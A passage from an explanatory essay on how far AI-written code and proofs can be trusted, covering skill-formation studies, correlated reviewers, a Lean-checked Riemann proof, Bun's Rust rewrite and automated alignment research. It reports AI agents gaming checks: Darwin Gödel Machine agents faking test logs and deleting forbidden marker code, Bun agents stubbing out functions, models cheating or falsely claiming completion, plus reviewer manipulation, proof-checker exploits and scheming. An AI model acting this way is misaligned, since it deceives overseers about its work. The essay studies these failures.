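*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested this with 52 developers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. The study randomly assigned half of the developers to work with a chat assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could write complete solutions on request. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, then took a quiz without AI. Its 14 questions, worth 27 points in total, covered concepts, reading code and finding errors.

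The developers with AI scored 4.15 points lower on average, or about 15% of the total. Anthropic, which supported the work, gives the averages as 50% with AI and 67% without. If AI made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance in about one in a hundred experiments. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which could easily have been chance. The score gap was widest on questions about finding errors, perhaps because the developers without AI had encountered and fixed more errors.

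The average combines people who used the assistant in very different ways. The four who handed over all the coding were the quickest, at 19.5 minutes, and averaged 39% on the quiz. Two others also had the assistant write the code, but then asked it questions until they understood the result. They took 24 minutes and averaged 86%. These groups are tiny and their members chose their own approach, so the two may have scored higher because they were better or more curious programmers. If the questions did raise their scores, asking them added less than five minutes.

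*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people understood a program they had just produced with AI help. Fifty-four computer science students built a small web game based on tic-tac-toe. Some used an agent that edited their code directly. The others used a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent users produced better programs in less time, but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code, which is conventionally a large effect.

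The students then had to add features to their games with help only from the chatbot. Agent users did slightly better because they started from better programs. After Balepur and colleagues adjusted for that head start, the agent users did worse. An employer who looked only at the finished work would not have seen a problem.

Other results are mixed. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students with AI scored 0.89 on a coding task, against 0.69 for those without. Immediately afterwards, 48% of the AI group could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 85% of the others. Recalling a line is a weak test of understanding, since an engineer may know exactly why a program is safe without remembering its wording. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found almost no difference in comprehension, with average scores of 3.22 out of 4 with AI and 3.23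 without. Its participants were trying to understand code, whereas those in the other experiments were trying to build something. Scores were also high in both groups, so the quiz may have been too easy to detect a difference.

These experiments were short, and the two larger effects come from students and mostly junior developers using models that suppliers have since replaced. The experiments can't show what happens to a team that maintains one program for years, which is where Naur thought a programmer's understanding mattered most. But they suggest that people who delegate the writing don't gain the understanding they would have gained by writing the code themselves. A plant owner who wants a responsible person at the supplier could ask an engineer there why the two valves can never open together, and see whether the engineer can answer without going back to the agent.

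### Ten reviewers

A supplier whose engineers can't explain why their AI process is reliable might offer reviews by other AI models instead. Suppose a controller is as likely as not to contain a fault, and each review passes sound work twice as often as faulty work. One pass moves the odds that the controller is sound from 1:1 to 2:1. Ten mediocre reviews can together provide as much evidence as one excellent review if they are independent. If all ten pass the controller, the odds rise to 2^10:1, or 1,024:1, and the chance of a fault falls to about 0.1%.

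Engineers once hoped to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately. A system could run all the versions and use the majority's answer, so it would fail only when most of them failed together. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile, and Knight and Leveson ran each one on a million inputs.

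Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time. But on 1,255 inputs at least two programs failed together, about ten times as many as expected if they failed independently, and on two inputs eight of them failed at once. Later analysis found that some of the programmers had made the same mistake without copying each other, while others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same difficult inputs. The experiment covered a single problem with student programmers, and several versions may still be safer than one, but it undermined the practice of multiplying the versions' failure rates as if they were unrelated.

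Different language models also tend to make mistakes on the same cases. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to make more similar errors, but so did larger and more accurate models, even those from different companies. A supplier that replaces weak reviewers with the best available may therefore reduce mistakes but also make the reviewers less independent of one another.

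The 60% figure makes independence between models a poor starting assumption, but it doesn't measure how often two models would pass the same faulty controller. Some wrong answers would tempt anyone, and the models are no longer current.

Suppose, then, that there is a 10% chance that the reviewers share a blind spot, so that they pass a faulty controller as readily as a sound one. The chance that a faulty controller passes all ten reviews, relative to the chance for a sound one, is

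0.9 × (1/2)^10 + 0.1 ≈ 0.101

Since the controller was equally likely to be faulty or sound beforehand, the chance that it is faulty given ten passes is 0.101/1.101, or about 9%.

| Reviews, all passed | Chance of a fault if independent | With a 10% chance of a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 35% |
| 3 | 11% | 18% |
| 5 | 3% | 11% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 9.1% |

The first few reviews are useful under either assumption. After that, more reviews of the same kind barely help, because the chance of a fault cannot fall below 0.1/1.1, or about 9.1%. If a controller that has passed ten reviews does have a fault, the fault is 99% likely to be in the blind spot, where an eleventh similar reviewer would also miss it.

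A single reviewer who doesn't share the blind spot reduces the risk much more. Even if that reviewer is no more discerning than the others, their approval cuts the chance of a fault from 9.2% to 4.8%. If they pass faulty work a tenth as often as sound work, the chance falls to about 1%. Such a reviewer probably needs different information more than a different manufacturer. If a specification omits the drain valve, ten models that read it may all approve the controller, but a technician who has walked round the plant may ask about the drain.

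A supplier can look for signs of a shared blind spot by planting known faults in sound programs, although nobody can know that the chance of such a blind spot is 10%. If the reviewers always pass sound work and are independent, all ten should miss about one planted fault in a thousand. If all ten miss the same ten faults out of a hundred, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems. Even a good result applies only to the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant.

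## How far can checking the product replace trust in an AI process?

Anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051 by multiplying. It doesn't matter whether the person who found the factors was an expert or guessed, because multiplying them would expose a wrong answer either way. A customer who can check a product this thoroughly doesn't need the process behind it to have a good record or an explanation.

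Few products allow such a check. The table ranks some common software checks roughly by how much they leave to trust, from least to most.

| Check | What a pass shows | What the customer still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | The stated property holds in every case | The statement, the assumptions and the checking program |
| Tests that existed before the AI began | The program gives the expected answers in the tested cases | The expected answers and all the untested cases |
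| Review by someone else | A reviewer looked and found nothing wrong | The reviewer's knowledge, care and independence |
| Tests that the AI wrote for its own code | The program agrees with the AI's understanding of the job | That understanding, and all the untested cases |

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function, which is closely connected with the prime numbers. According to the hypothesis, the infinitely many points where this function equals zero all lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. By 2021, computers had checked more than 12 trillion of these points without finding one off the line. Mathematicians have never accepted this record as a proof. They know of another pattern in the primes that holds for every number anyone has tested but fails somewhere below 10^317.

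Claimed proofs of the Riemann Hypothesis appear every year, and almost all are wrong, according to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026). On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. It came with a four-page note but no paper. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct.

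A formal proof can be checked quickly because the check is mechanical. The proof is written out in steps that use only the basic rules of logic, and a small part of Lean, the kernel, tests whether each step follows those rules. Other parts of Lean help people find and write proofs. A mistake by those parts, or by an AI that writes the proof, does little harm because the kernel should reject any bad step. If the kernel works, a proof that passes shows that the formal statement follows from the axioms, whoever or whatever wrote it.

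This kind of check used to take a great deal of work. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that people spent about 20 work-years on the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. In 2026 Anthropic's models wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. AI has therefore made the strongest check much faster, and it has also produced more work that needs checking.

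### What people still had to examine

The kernel can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is a whole number 3 or more. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version that looks right but allows zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ refutes it. Lean accepts this version as a well-formed statement, although no valid proof of it could exist. An error that makes a statement trivially true is more dangerous, because the kernel would accept a proof of it. For example, if the theorem applied only to values of n both above 3 and below 2, it would be true simply because no such values exist.

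People had settled the statement of the Riemann hypothesis beforehand. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described a formal version for Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, over a year before the proof. Experts had examined it with no particular proof in mind. After Alpöge's release, two separate tools confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement.

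Many theorems don't already have such a statement. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. Xena reports that in about 38 of these the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so.

Sometimes the statement is too long to check easily. The company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a famously long theorem in algebra. The definitions needed to state it take up about 5,600 lines of an AI-generated library, and Xena knew of nobody who claimed to have checked all the hardest ones. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's code proves the theorem with them. A wrong definition would often make the theorem false, so the proof does support the definitions, but this means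 relying partly on the product to check its own specification.

People also need to check the axioms, because Lean lets an author declare anything as an axiom, including the conclusion. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, which much of Mathlib also uses.

Checking the product still depends on whether the checker works. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem about whole numbers. The disproof was wrong, but Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a slightly out-of-date version of nanoda, a checker that someone else had written in another programming language. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the disproof exploited two unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel failed to inspect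 one part of an expression, and the disproof put something there that the old nanoda wrongly allowed.

Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) used this case to question the value of second checkers. Its author knew of no instance of one catching a false proof that the first had accepted. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI-assisted search had found more mistakes in the kernel and that nanoda caught all of them. Because these mistakes came from a deliberate search, they show that a second checker can help but not how often it will.

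The Collatz case also shows a limit to relying on the number of checkers. Two unrelated bugs would hardly ever affect the same honest proof, but someone searching for a false proof can look for an input that triggers both. Lean's reference manual therefore puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious code. This is a precaution; Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, says he has yet to see an AI agent exploit a Lean bug without being asked.

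For the Riemann hypothesis, the communities ran several checkers, written in different programming languages, on an exported copy of the proof that could not run any hidden code. The export was sensible because in September, Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, had exploited a bug outside the kernel to make Lean display its marks of approval beside a nonsensical proof. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of the Riemann proof that was only about 76,000 lines long, also written with Claude. Rubinstein ran six checkers on it, and all of them accepted it.

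Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true, but they are still working out why. The Lean code covers the full argument, but the 265-page draft explanation that Rubinstein had by late November relied on thirteen unproved intermediate claims. People can use the theorem without the explanation, but they would probably need it to prove a related theorem, much as Naur's second group needed more than a working compiler to extend it.

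### A million lines and an old set of tests

Nobody has a short formal statement of everything a large program should do. The nearest substitute is often an older program that already does it, together with the tests its developers wrote over the years.

Bun, a program for running and packaging JavaScript code, had both. Its developers had written it in the language Zig, and memory errors kept causing crashes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how about 64 Claude agents at a time translated the 535,000 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Sumner created Bun and now works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

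The tests were in a third language, TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on the new version. On one platform, about 60,000 tests made nearly 1.4 million separate comparisons. The agents didn't delete or skip any tests, and Sumner confirmed by hand that the tests were running. This mattered because some agents, when asked to get the code to compile, had replaced troublesome functions with empty stand-ins. Such a program compiles, but it fails any test that needs the missing functions.

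Sumner also had other evidence:

- The Rust compiler rejects ordinary code that uses memory after releasing it, whatever input the program might receive. This is a proof of one narrow property, and it didn't cover the roughly 4% of the code that sits in blocks marked "unsafe".
- At least two other Claude agents reviewed each change. They saw the change without the writer's reasoning, and their instructions were to find out how it was wrong. They caught several serious memory errors in code that had compiled.
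- Sumner compared many of the new files with the originals.

On 14 May, when every test passed on all six platforms, Sumner made the Rust code Bun's main version, but he judged that the evidence did not yet justify a public release. The team then ran 11 rounds of AI security review. It also tested the program's parsers continuously on generated inputs, about 100 billion in all, which led to around 15 proposed fixes. On 17 June, Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code began to use the new version. Willison (2026) confirmed this by finding an unreleased version of Bun in his own copy of Claude Code. According to Sumner, startup became 10% faster on Linux, but otherwise hardly anyone noticed the change. In early July, the public could try a preview, but the full release was not yet out.

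This approach builds confidence in stages, and the early stages were useful. By July the team knew of 19 faults that the translation had introduced and the tests had missed, and it had fixed them all. In one case, a line that checked an assumption also did some necessary work. Rust drops such lines from finished releases, so the feature worked in the developers' builds but failed for users. In another, an agent had left in a temporary number that cut the limit on stored long filenames from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which real projects exceeded.

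Most of these faults came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. Bun's old tests reflected years of experience with what goes wrong in a Zig program, and nobody had needed to test for translation mistakes. The old program also passed these tests, so they couldn't catch errors copied from it. The agents copied one such error, an off-by-one mistake, and it came to light only because Rust stops a program that tries to write past the end of a list.

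The new version fixes 128 faults in the old one, ranging from crashes to help text in the wrong colour. People have found only 19 new faults, so it looks like a good improvement overall, but there may be others they haven't found.

### Tests that an AI writes for its own code

One of the 19 faults added a stray letter to package names on the screen, so that "oxfmt" appeared as "oxfmtr". If an agent had written a new test for that screen by running the new program and recording its output as correct, the test would have expected "oxfmtr". The faulty program would have passed the test, and a corrected one would have failed it. If the agent had recorded the old program's output instead, the test would have expected "oxfmt" and exposed the fault.

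An AI wrote the test in both cases, but the expected answer came from a different source in each. When the old program supplies the answer, an agent that misunderstands the code can leave out an important test but can't make a wrong result count as right. AI-written tests can then be very useful, because an agent can write thousands of them, including for edge cases that the original developers ignored.

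The answers for a new product have to come from the specification or from someone who knows the job, because there is no predecessor to supply them. An agent that misreads a sensor value of 0 will put the mistake into both its program and its tests, as in the valve example. A separate agent that writes the tests from the same specification may avoid a careless misreading, but if the sentence about the sensor is ambiguous, both agents may still misread it in the same way.

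A supplier can at least find out whether a set of tests can detect mistakes. It can break the program on purpose, for instance by letting both valves open together, and see whether any test fails. If none does, the tests weren't checking that behaviour. A failure shows that the tests respond to changes, but not that the original behaviour was right.

### Who runs the check

Car companies already require a review of every change to safety-critical software, and they trace each change to a written requirement. *Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb et al., 2026) describes an AI assistant built for this work at the car-parts maker AUMOVIO. The assistant has separate tools to generate, edit and verify code. A developer can run the verification tool at any time, on any code, whereas most coding agents decide for themselves when to check their work. The reasoning is that a model is badly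 placed to judge whether code it produced needs a closer look.

Nine developers tried the assistant for two weeks on real projects. They reported using verification more than the other two tools, and they used it on their own code as well as the AI's. This suggests developers want a check they control. The pilot was too small and short to show whether the finished software had fewer faults.

In the same study, Zinovyeva and colleagues compared models by turning some of AUMOVIO's coding rules into simple programs that search for patterns in the text. AI-generated C code scored better on these checks than code that the company's engineers had written and shipped. The researchers attribute this to what the checks measure, not to better code. The models' instructions had included the same rules, with examples of conforming code, so the models could follow the visible patterns whether or not doing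 so made a given function safer.

Separating the reviewer from the writer also means not showing the reviewer the writer's arguments. Zinovyeva and colleagues cite experiments by Mitropoulos and others in which the description attached to a change swayed automated reviewers. An attacker who could try out descriptions on a copy of the reviewing system got past it in every case tested. Bun's reviewers saw only the code, which protected them from this, but they were the same model as the writers and may have missed the same errors.

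How much separation is worthwhile depends on the work. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*. One worked for a firm that plans airline crews, where AI generates 22% of the production code. Another designs driver-assistance systems that should fail less than once in 100 million hours, a rate no reviewer can confirm by reading code. A third described a customer who wanted an underwater vehicle to work at the press of a button, which would require splitting the project into 250 parts that engineers could test. Bosch and colleagues hypothesize that a firm should match the authority it gives AI to its means of checking the work, but their 18 interviews can't test this.

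### Language models under the rules for tools

The qualification rules for engineering tools were written with compilers and test programs in mind, but they also apply to language models because they depend on what a tool's mistakes could do. ISO 26262 exempts tools whose errors would very probably be caught by later checks. Similarly, DO-178C requires a tool to be qualified when it replaces or reduces a required activity and nobody verifies its output.

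A company can let a model write code without qualifying the model, as long as the code goes through every review and test that a person's code would. If the model takes over the review and the company drops a human reviewer, the model could miss a fault, so the company would have to qualify the model. That would be difficult because a language model has no complete specification to test it against, it may answer the same question differently on different days, and the supplier may replace it within weeks unless the company runs its own copy.

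It is easier to let the model make proposals and have an ordinary program, which engineers know how to qualify, check them. Zinovyeva and colleagues recommend something similar. They treat their own pattern checks as a simplified aid and say that production use requires the car industry's established checking programs.

This moves most of the trust from the model to the later checks, which is sensible if those checks catch a model's mistakes as well as they caught people's. Companies can't assume they do, because the checks were developed around the mistakes that human programmers make. In METR's study, experienced maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. Companies could measure the difference by planting faults, as they can for AI reviewers.

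### Where the regress stops

Every check runs on software that somebody also has to trust. Ken Thompson illustrated this problem in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* with an altered compiler that recognises two programs. When it translates the login program, it adds a secret password. When it translates the compiler's own source code, it adds both alterations to the new copy. The attacker can then delete the alterations from the source code. Anyone who reads the source will find nothing wrong, but every compiler built with the altered one will still contain them.

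In the 2000s, David A. Wheeler worked out a remedy that a company can use if it suspects its compiler, has that compiler's source code, and can get a second compiler from unrelated people.

1. The company translates the suspect compiler's source with the second compiler. The result is a new compiler that does what the source describes, though its machine code looks different.
2. It uses this new compiler to translate the same source again.
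3. It compares the result, bit by bit, with the suspect compiler.

If the suspect compiler came from that source by translating itself, the two should be identical. If they match, either the suspect compiler is faithful to its source or the second compiler contains the same alteration. The second compiler can be slow and have other faults, as long as it translates this one program correctly. Wheeler applied the method to GCC, one of the most widely used compilers, and also used it to expose a small compiler that someone had deliberately corrupted. A match doesn't show whether the source is good, so people still have to read it.

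Lean's developers have done something similar with their checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one called con-leche. Claude wrote con-leche under close supervision by Joachim Breitner, and also wrote a proof that con-leche never accepts a proof of a false statement. Lean's older kernel checked Claude's proof, which assumes that set theory is consistent. A fault in Lean's compiler could still make con-leche go wrong, so Breitner used AI to produce a second version in Rust, with a proof that it follows the same method. Rust's compiler is unlikely to have the same fault as Lean's.

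AI therefore wrote the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the programs that checked it, and the proof that this program is sound. This differs from Roxanne testing her fuel gauge by reading it, because the older kernel and other people's checkers also checked the Riemann proof, and any of them could have rejected it. The regress ends with set theory, some computers and a handful of programs by different people. Nobody can prove that these are free of faults, but a false theorem would have to pass every checker.

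### Requirements that nobody can fully check

A check needs something to compare the product with. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with software that breaks an implicit rule about how it should work. An online shop that applies the same discount twice doesn't crash, so feeding it billions of random inputs may reveal nothing. Anthropic tried four ways of using language models to find such faults and got the best results from the simplest. Such a search can find faults but can't show that none are left, because nobody has a complete list of the rules.

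Some requirements concern people. A proof can't establish that pilots will respond in time to an alarm, or that next year's programmers will understand the code they inherit. Engineers can and should study a sample of pilots or programmers, but then they are again predicting from past cases.

Others concern surroundings that nobody can describe in full. A carmaker can prove that a simple subsystem applies the brakes whenever its sensor reports an obstacle, but not that the sensor will report every obstacle on every road. For that it needs evidence from many miles of driving, which has the same limits as any record of past success. Testing can also take too long. If a valve seal has to last for thirty years, a laboratory can speed up its aging with heat, but the engineers then rely on a theory that relates a month at high temperature to a decade at a lower one.

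The plant owner can have a proof that two particular valves never open together, but nobody can prove that these are the only two that matter. To judge whether the engineers' list of valves is complete, the owner has to rely on how they drew it up, whether they walked round the plant first, and how often their earlier lists left something out.

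## Can AI be trusted to develop its successors?

If an AI agent helps build the next agent, a fault in its work can affect everything the next agent makes, including the agent after that, whereas a fault in a valve controller usually stays in that controller. Two designs for self-improving programs each depend almost entirely on one of the two grounds for trust. One changes its own code only after proving that the change is beneficial, while the other relies on test results.

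### Proof or test results

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that can rewrite any part of itself. One part of the program works on its task while another searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, its code, its surroundings and what counts as success. The machine switches to new code only when it has proved that switching now will bring more success than continuing to search with the old code. The value of continuing to search includes anything better it might find later, so the machine shouldn't accept a small improvement that rules out a larger one.

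The proof is an independent reason to trust a change, so even the machine's first change needs no track record. But the proof depends on the axioms, which could omit the plant's drain valve just as a specification can. The rule is also very restrictive. The logician Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof, so the machine may have to reject changes that would have helped.

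Another problem arises when the new version will go on proving things and acting on them. Ideally, the old version would approve it only after proving that whatever the new one proves is true. Martin Löb's 1955 theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind can't prove that about itself in general. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff pointed out in 2013 that an agent reasoning this way could approve only successors with weaker axioms than its own, unless it accepted something without proof. Lean's developers did this in a mild form when they relied on a proof that assumes set theory is consistent.

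For most practical software, nobody knows how to write suitable axioms, let alone find the proofs. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces proof with testing. The system starts with a simple coding agent, a program built around a language model that stays the same throughout. It then repeats four steps:

1. It picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants.
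2. That agent looks at a task it failed and edits its own code to do better.
3. The edited agent attempts a set of benchmark problems.
4. If the edited agent still works and can still edit code, it joins the archive with its score.

Low-scoring agents stay in the archive but are less likely to have descendants. After 80 rounds, the best score had risen from 20% to 50% on problems from SWE-bench and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. Some of the improvements also helped when the researchers substituted a different language model, so they weren't specific to the original one.

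Zhang and colleagues also caught the system gaming a measure. Some agents claimed to have run tests that they hadn't, and wrote false logs of the results. The researchers scored agents on whether such claims were true, using markers that the agent's code wrote whenever it actually used a tool. One descendant got a perfect score by deleting the code that wrote the markers, although its instructions forbade this. The check then had no markers to compare the claims with, so it reported no false ones. The researchers discovered the deletion because the archive let them trace every change. A Gödel machine with a badly chosen measure of success could make the same change after proving that it raised the score.

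Later systems keep the testing but try to use the results better. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Schmidhuber and others published in October 2025, judges an agent by the scores of its descendants, because the agent's own score is a poor guide to how good they will be. The Statistical Gödel Machine, from the same month, requires each change to pass a test of statistical confidence and limits the chance of error over the whole run. If each accepted change has an independent 5% chance of being a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake after 50 changes is 92%. To keep that chance at 5%, each change can have only a 0.1% chance of being a mistake. The statistical test protects against lucky scores, but an agent that deletes the markers would still pass with high confidence.

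### From one agent to the next

These programs get better at tasks that a computer can mark. AI developers also want AI to help with alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that handing this work to AI could make people confident in a dangerous system, even if no AI tries to sabotage the research.

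One proposal involves a chain of increasingly capable agents. People first establish that Agent 0 isn't scheming, or covertly pursuing its own goal. Agent 0 and human researchers then study how to make Agent 1 safe, and combine their findings to estimate the probability that Agent 1 isn't scheming. If that probability is high enough, the developer releases Agent 1, which joins the work on Agent 2. People do a smaller share of the research at each step. This is less circular than the bootstrapping argument because each agent certifies a different one, but a mistake about Agent 1 can undermine every later assessment.

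Nobody can safely give a powerful agent the chance to do serious harm and wait to see whether it does, so researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and measurements of a model's internal activity. Someone must then judge what the results imply about the agent's behaviour in real use. Bowkis and colleagues call this a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, one that has no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They compare it with nineteenth-century physicists' belief that light travelled through an invisible "aether", which persisted without good evidence until experiments and a new theory displaced it.

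Combining the findings is another such task. Ten papers may each give some evidence that Agent 1 is safe, but if all ten rest on the same mistaken theory of how AI models behave, together they are much weaker evidence than they seem. This can happen even if every paper draws correct conclusions about its own experiment and states its uncertainty honestly.

Human researchers make these mistakes too. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect the mistakes in AI-made research to be harder to find:

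- Training on human approval selects against the errors that reviewers notice, so the remaining ones tend to be those they miss.
- An AI may make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, it might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under examination that it is in a test.
- Agents with the same weights and training are likely to make the same errors.
- Agents produce so much research that people will have to review it quickly.
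- Some arguments about very capable systems may be beyond anyone's ability to follow.

In most sciences, later work corrects such errors. But an overconfident safety assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous agent, and the first clear sign of the mistake might be a catastrophe. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents must do these tasks reliably the first time.

The strongest part of the argument is about combining evidence, which requires only ordinary probability. The claim that AI errors will be harder to find than human ones is more speculative. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which researchers gave models impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished 29% of the time. But they acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. Nobody has measured how many mistakes reviewers miss in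 AI-made alignment research and in comparable human work.

### Judging the work and the worker

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), is more hopeful, although he takes many of the same dangers seriously. He distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it, which corresponds closely to the engineers' distinction between product evidence and process evidence. Most real judgements use both. A detective who hears a long, consistent alibi believes it partly because of the story itself and partly because few people could invent one like it. The same alibi would be weaker evidence if the suspect were far cleverer than any human.

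People can judge outputs by reading the research themselves or with AI's help. They might divide a hard question into easier ones, or have two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. These methods are called scalable oversight. Carlsmith doubts they would let untrained people judge new work in string theory. But he is interested in AI that matches the best human researchers, and its work should be easier for people to judge than the work of AI far more capable than they are.

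People can judge the process by studying how an AI's behaviour carries over from work they can check to work they can't. Suppose researchers can mark physics problems at the first two levels of difficulty but not the third. They can train a model on the first level and test it on the second. If it does well, they have some evidence about the third. Like a track record, this method treats the step from level one to level two as a past case that resembles the step from two to three, and the researchers still need a reason to think the steps are alike. Carlsmith accepts that the method fails if the AI is scheming, because it could behave well at level two to gain trust at level three.

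He proposes that developers automate empirical alignment research first and use large amounts of it to improve the methods for judging conceptual research. He thinks empirical alignment research resembles ordinary science. Biologists, for example, disagree about which experiments are worth doing, but they have been able to test their ideas with experiments, and their field has made clear progress. Conceptual research, where people mostly have to think a question through, has a much weaker record.

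Bowkis and colleagues reply in effect that even the early, apparently clear-cut work requires judgement. An agent that tests a model has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test and how to read the result. Carlsmith could answer that a biologist makes similar decisions. The two sides differ mostly over how far experiments can correct mistakes in alignment research before those mistakes matter. Carlsmith himself notes that a failed attempt to make AI more capable wastes a training run, whereas a flaw in the argument for an AI's safety may leave no chance to try again.

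Carlsmith agrees with Bowkis and colleagues on some of what to do next. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one set of agents hide errors in a collection of research papers while people and other agents try to find them. They also suggest testing whether a given method helps non-experts correctly answer questions that experts can settle. Both are empirical projects of the kind Carlsmith wants to automate first. In both, researchers have known answers, which the real task lacks.

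### Who wrote the safety argument?

Carlsmith's plan relies on experiments to judge methods that AI has written. *Automation collapse*, an essay about such plans, asks what those experiments can establish. It distinguishes three ways of using AI to develop a safe system:

| What people write | What the AI writes | How people check it |
|---|---|---|
| The overall method | The details | By arguing that no detail can make the method unsafe |
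| A rough idea and the tests | The method | By looking at test results |
| Standards for judging the research | The method, new experiments and the reasoning | By examining the reasoning as well as the results |

The essay claims that the second way reduces to the first. Suppose an AI agent invents a new training method that nobody understands, and people accept it because the resulting model passes their tests. Their confidence then depends on an argument that the tests would have caught an unsafe model. People had to supply that argument, and it covers the agent, the search and the tests together. In effect, they have written a safety method, which is to search in this way and keep whatever passes. It deserves as much scrutiny as any other human-written method and can fail for the same reasons, such as systematic mistakes by the human judges.

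A long list of passed tests therefore can't replace an independent reason for trusting the tests, though the automation can still be useful because the agent may search much faster than people could. The essay recommends writing down the independent reason before the automated work begins, then asking whether a simpler arrangement would do. If people need the agent mainly to find situations where a model misbehaves, they may be able to train a narrower attacking program instead and run it under tighter security.

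The third way avoids the collapse by having people read the AI's reasoning. This depends more on people's ability to judge that reasoning, which Bowkis and colleagues expect to be a problem.

### Ten measurable failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested how well AI agents do when success is measurable. They chose ten known alignment failures and had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce each one in a small open model with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. Five agents at a time worked on each failure, for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, wrote a short paper describing its method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score from a separate program. It could see the other agents' results but not the test questions.

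The score was the geometric mean of results on three to five benchmarks, where 0% meant the model was no better than before training and 100% meant it was perfect. A method that left the model no better on just one benchmark therefore got zero overall.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
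| Deception | States something it privately knows to be false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Answers a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | 41% |
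| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The agents could have scored well on the benchmarks they optimised mainly by finding what those benchmarks reward, so Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark per failure secret from them. The top method beat the untrained model on the secret benchmark in all ten cases. The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. When an AI auditor held conversations designed to provoke the bad behaviour, the trained models did better for almost every failure and conversation length. But the improvement didn't carry over when the agents optimised only one benchmark.

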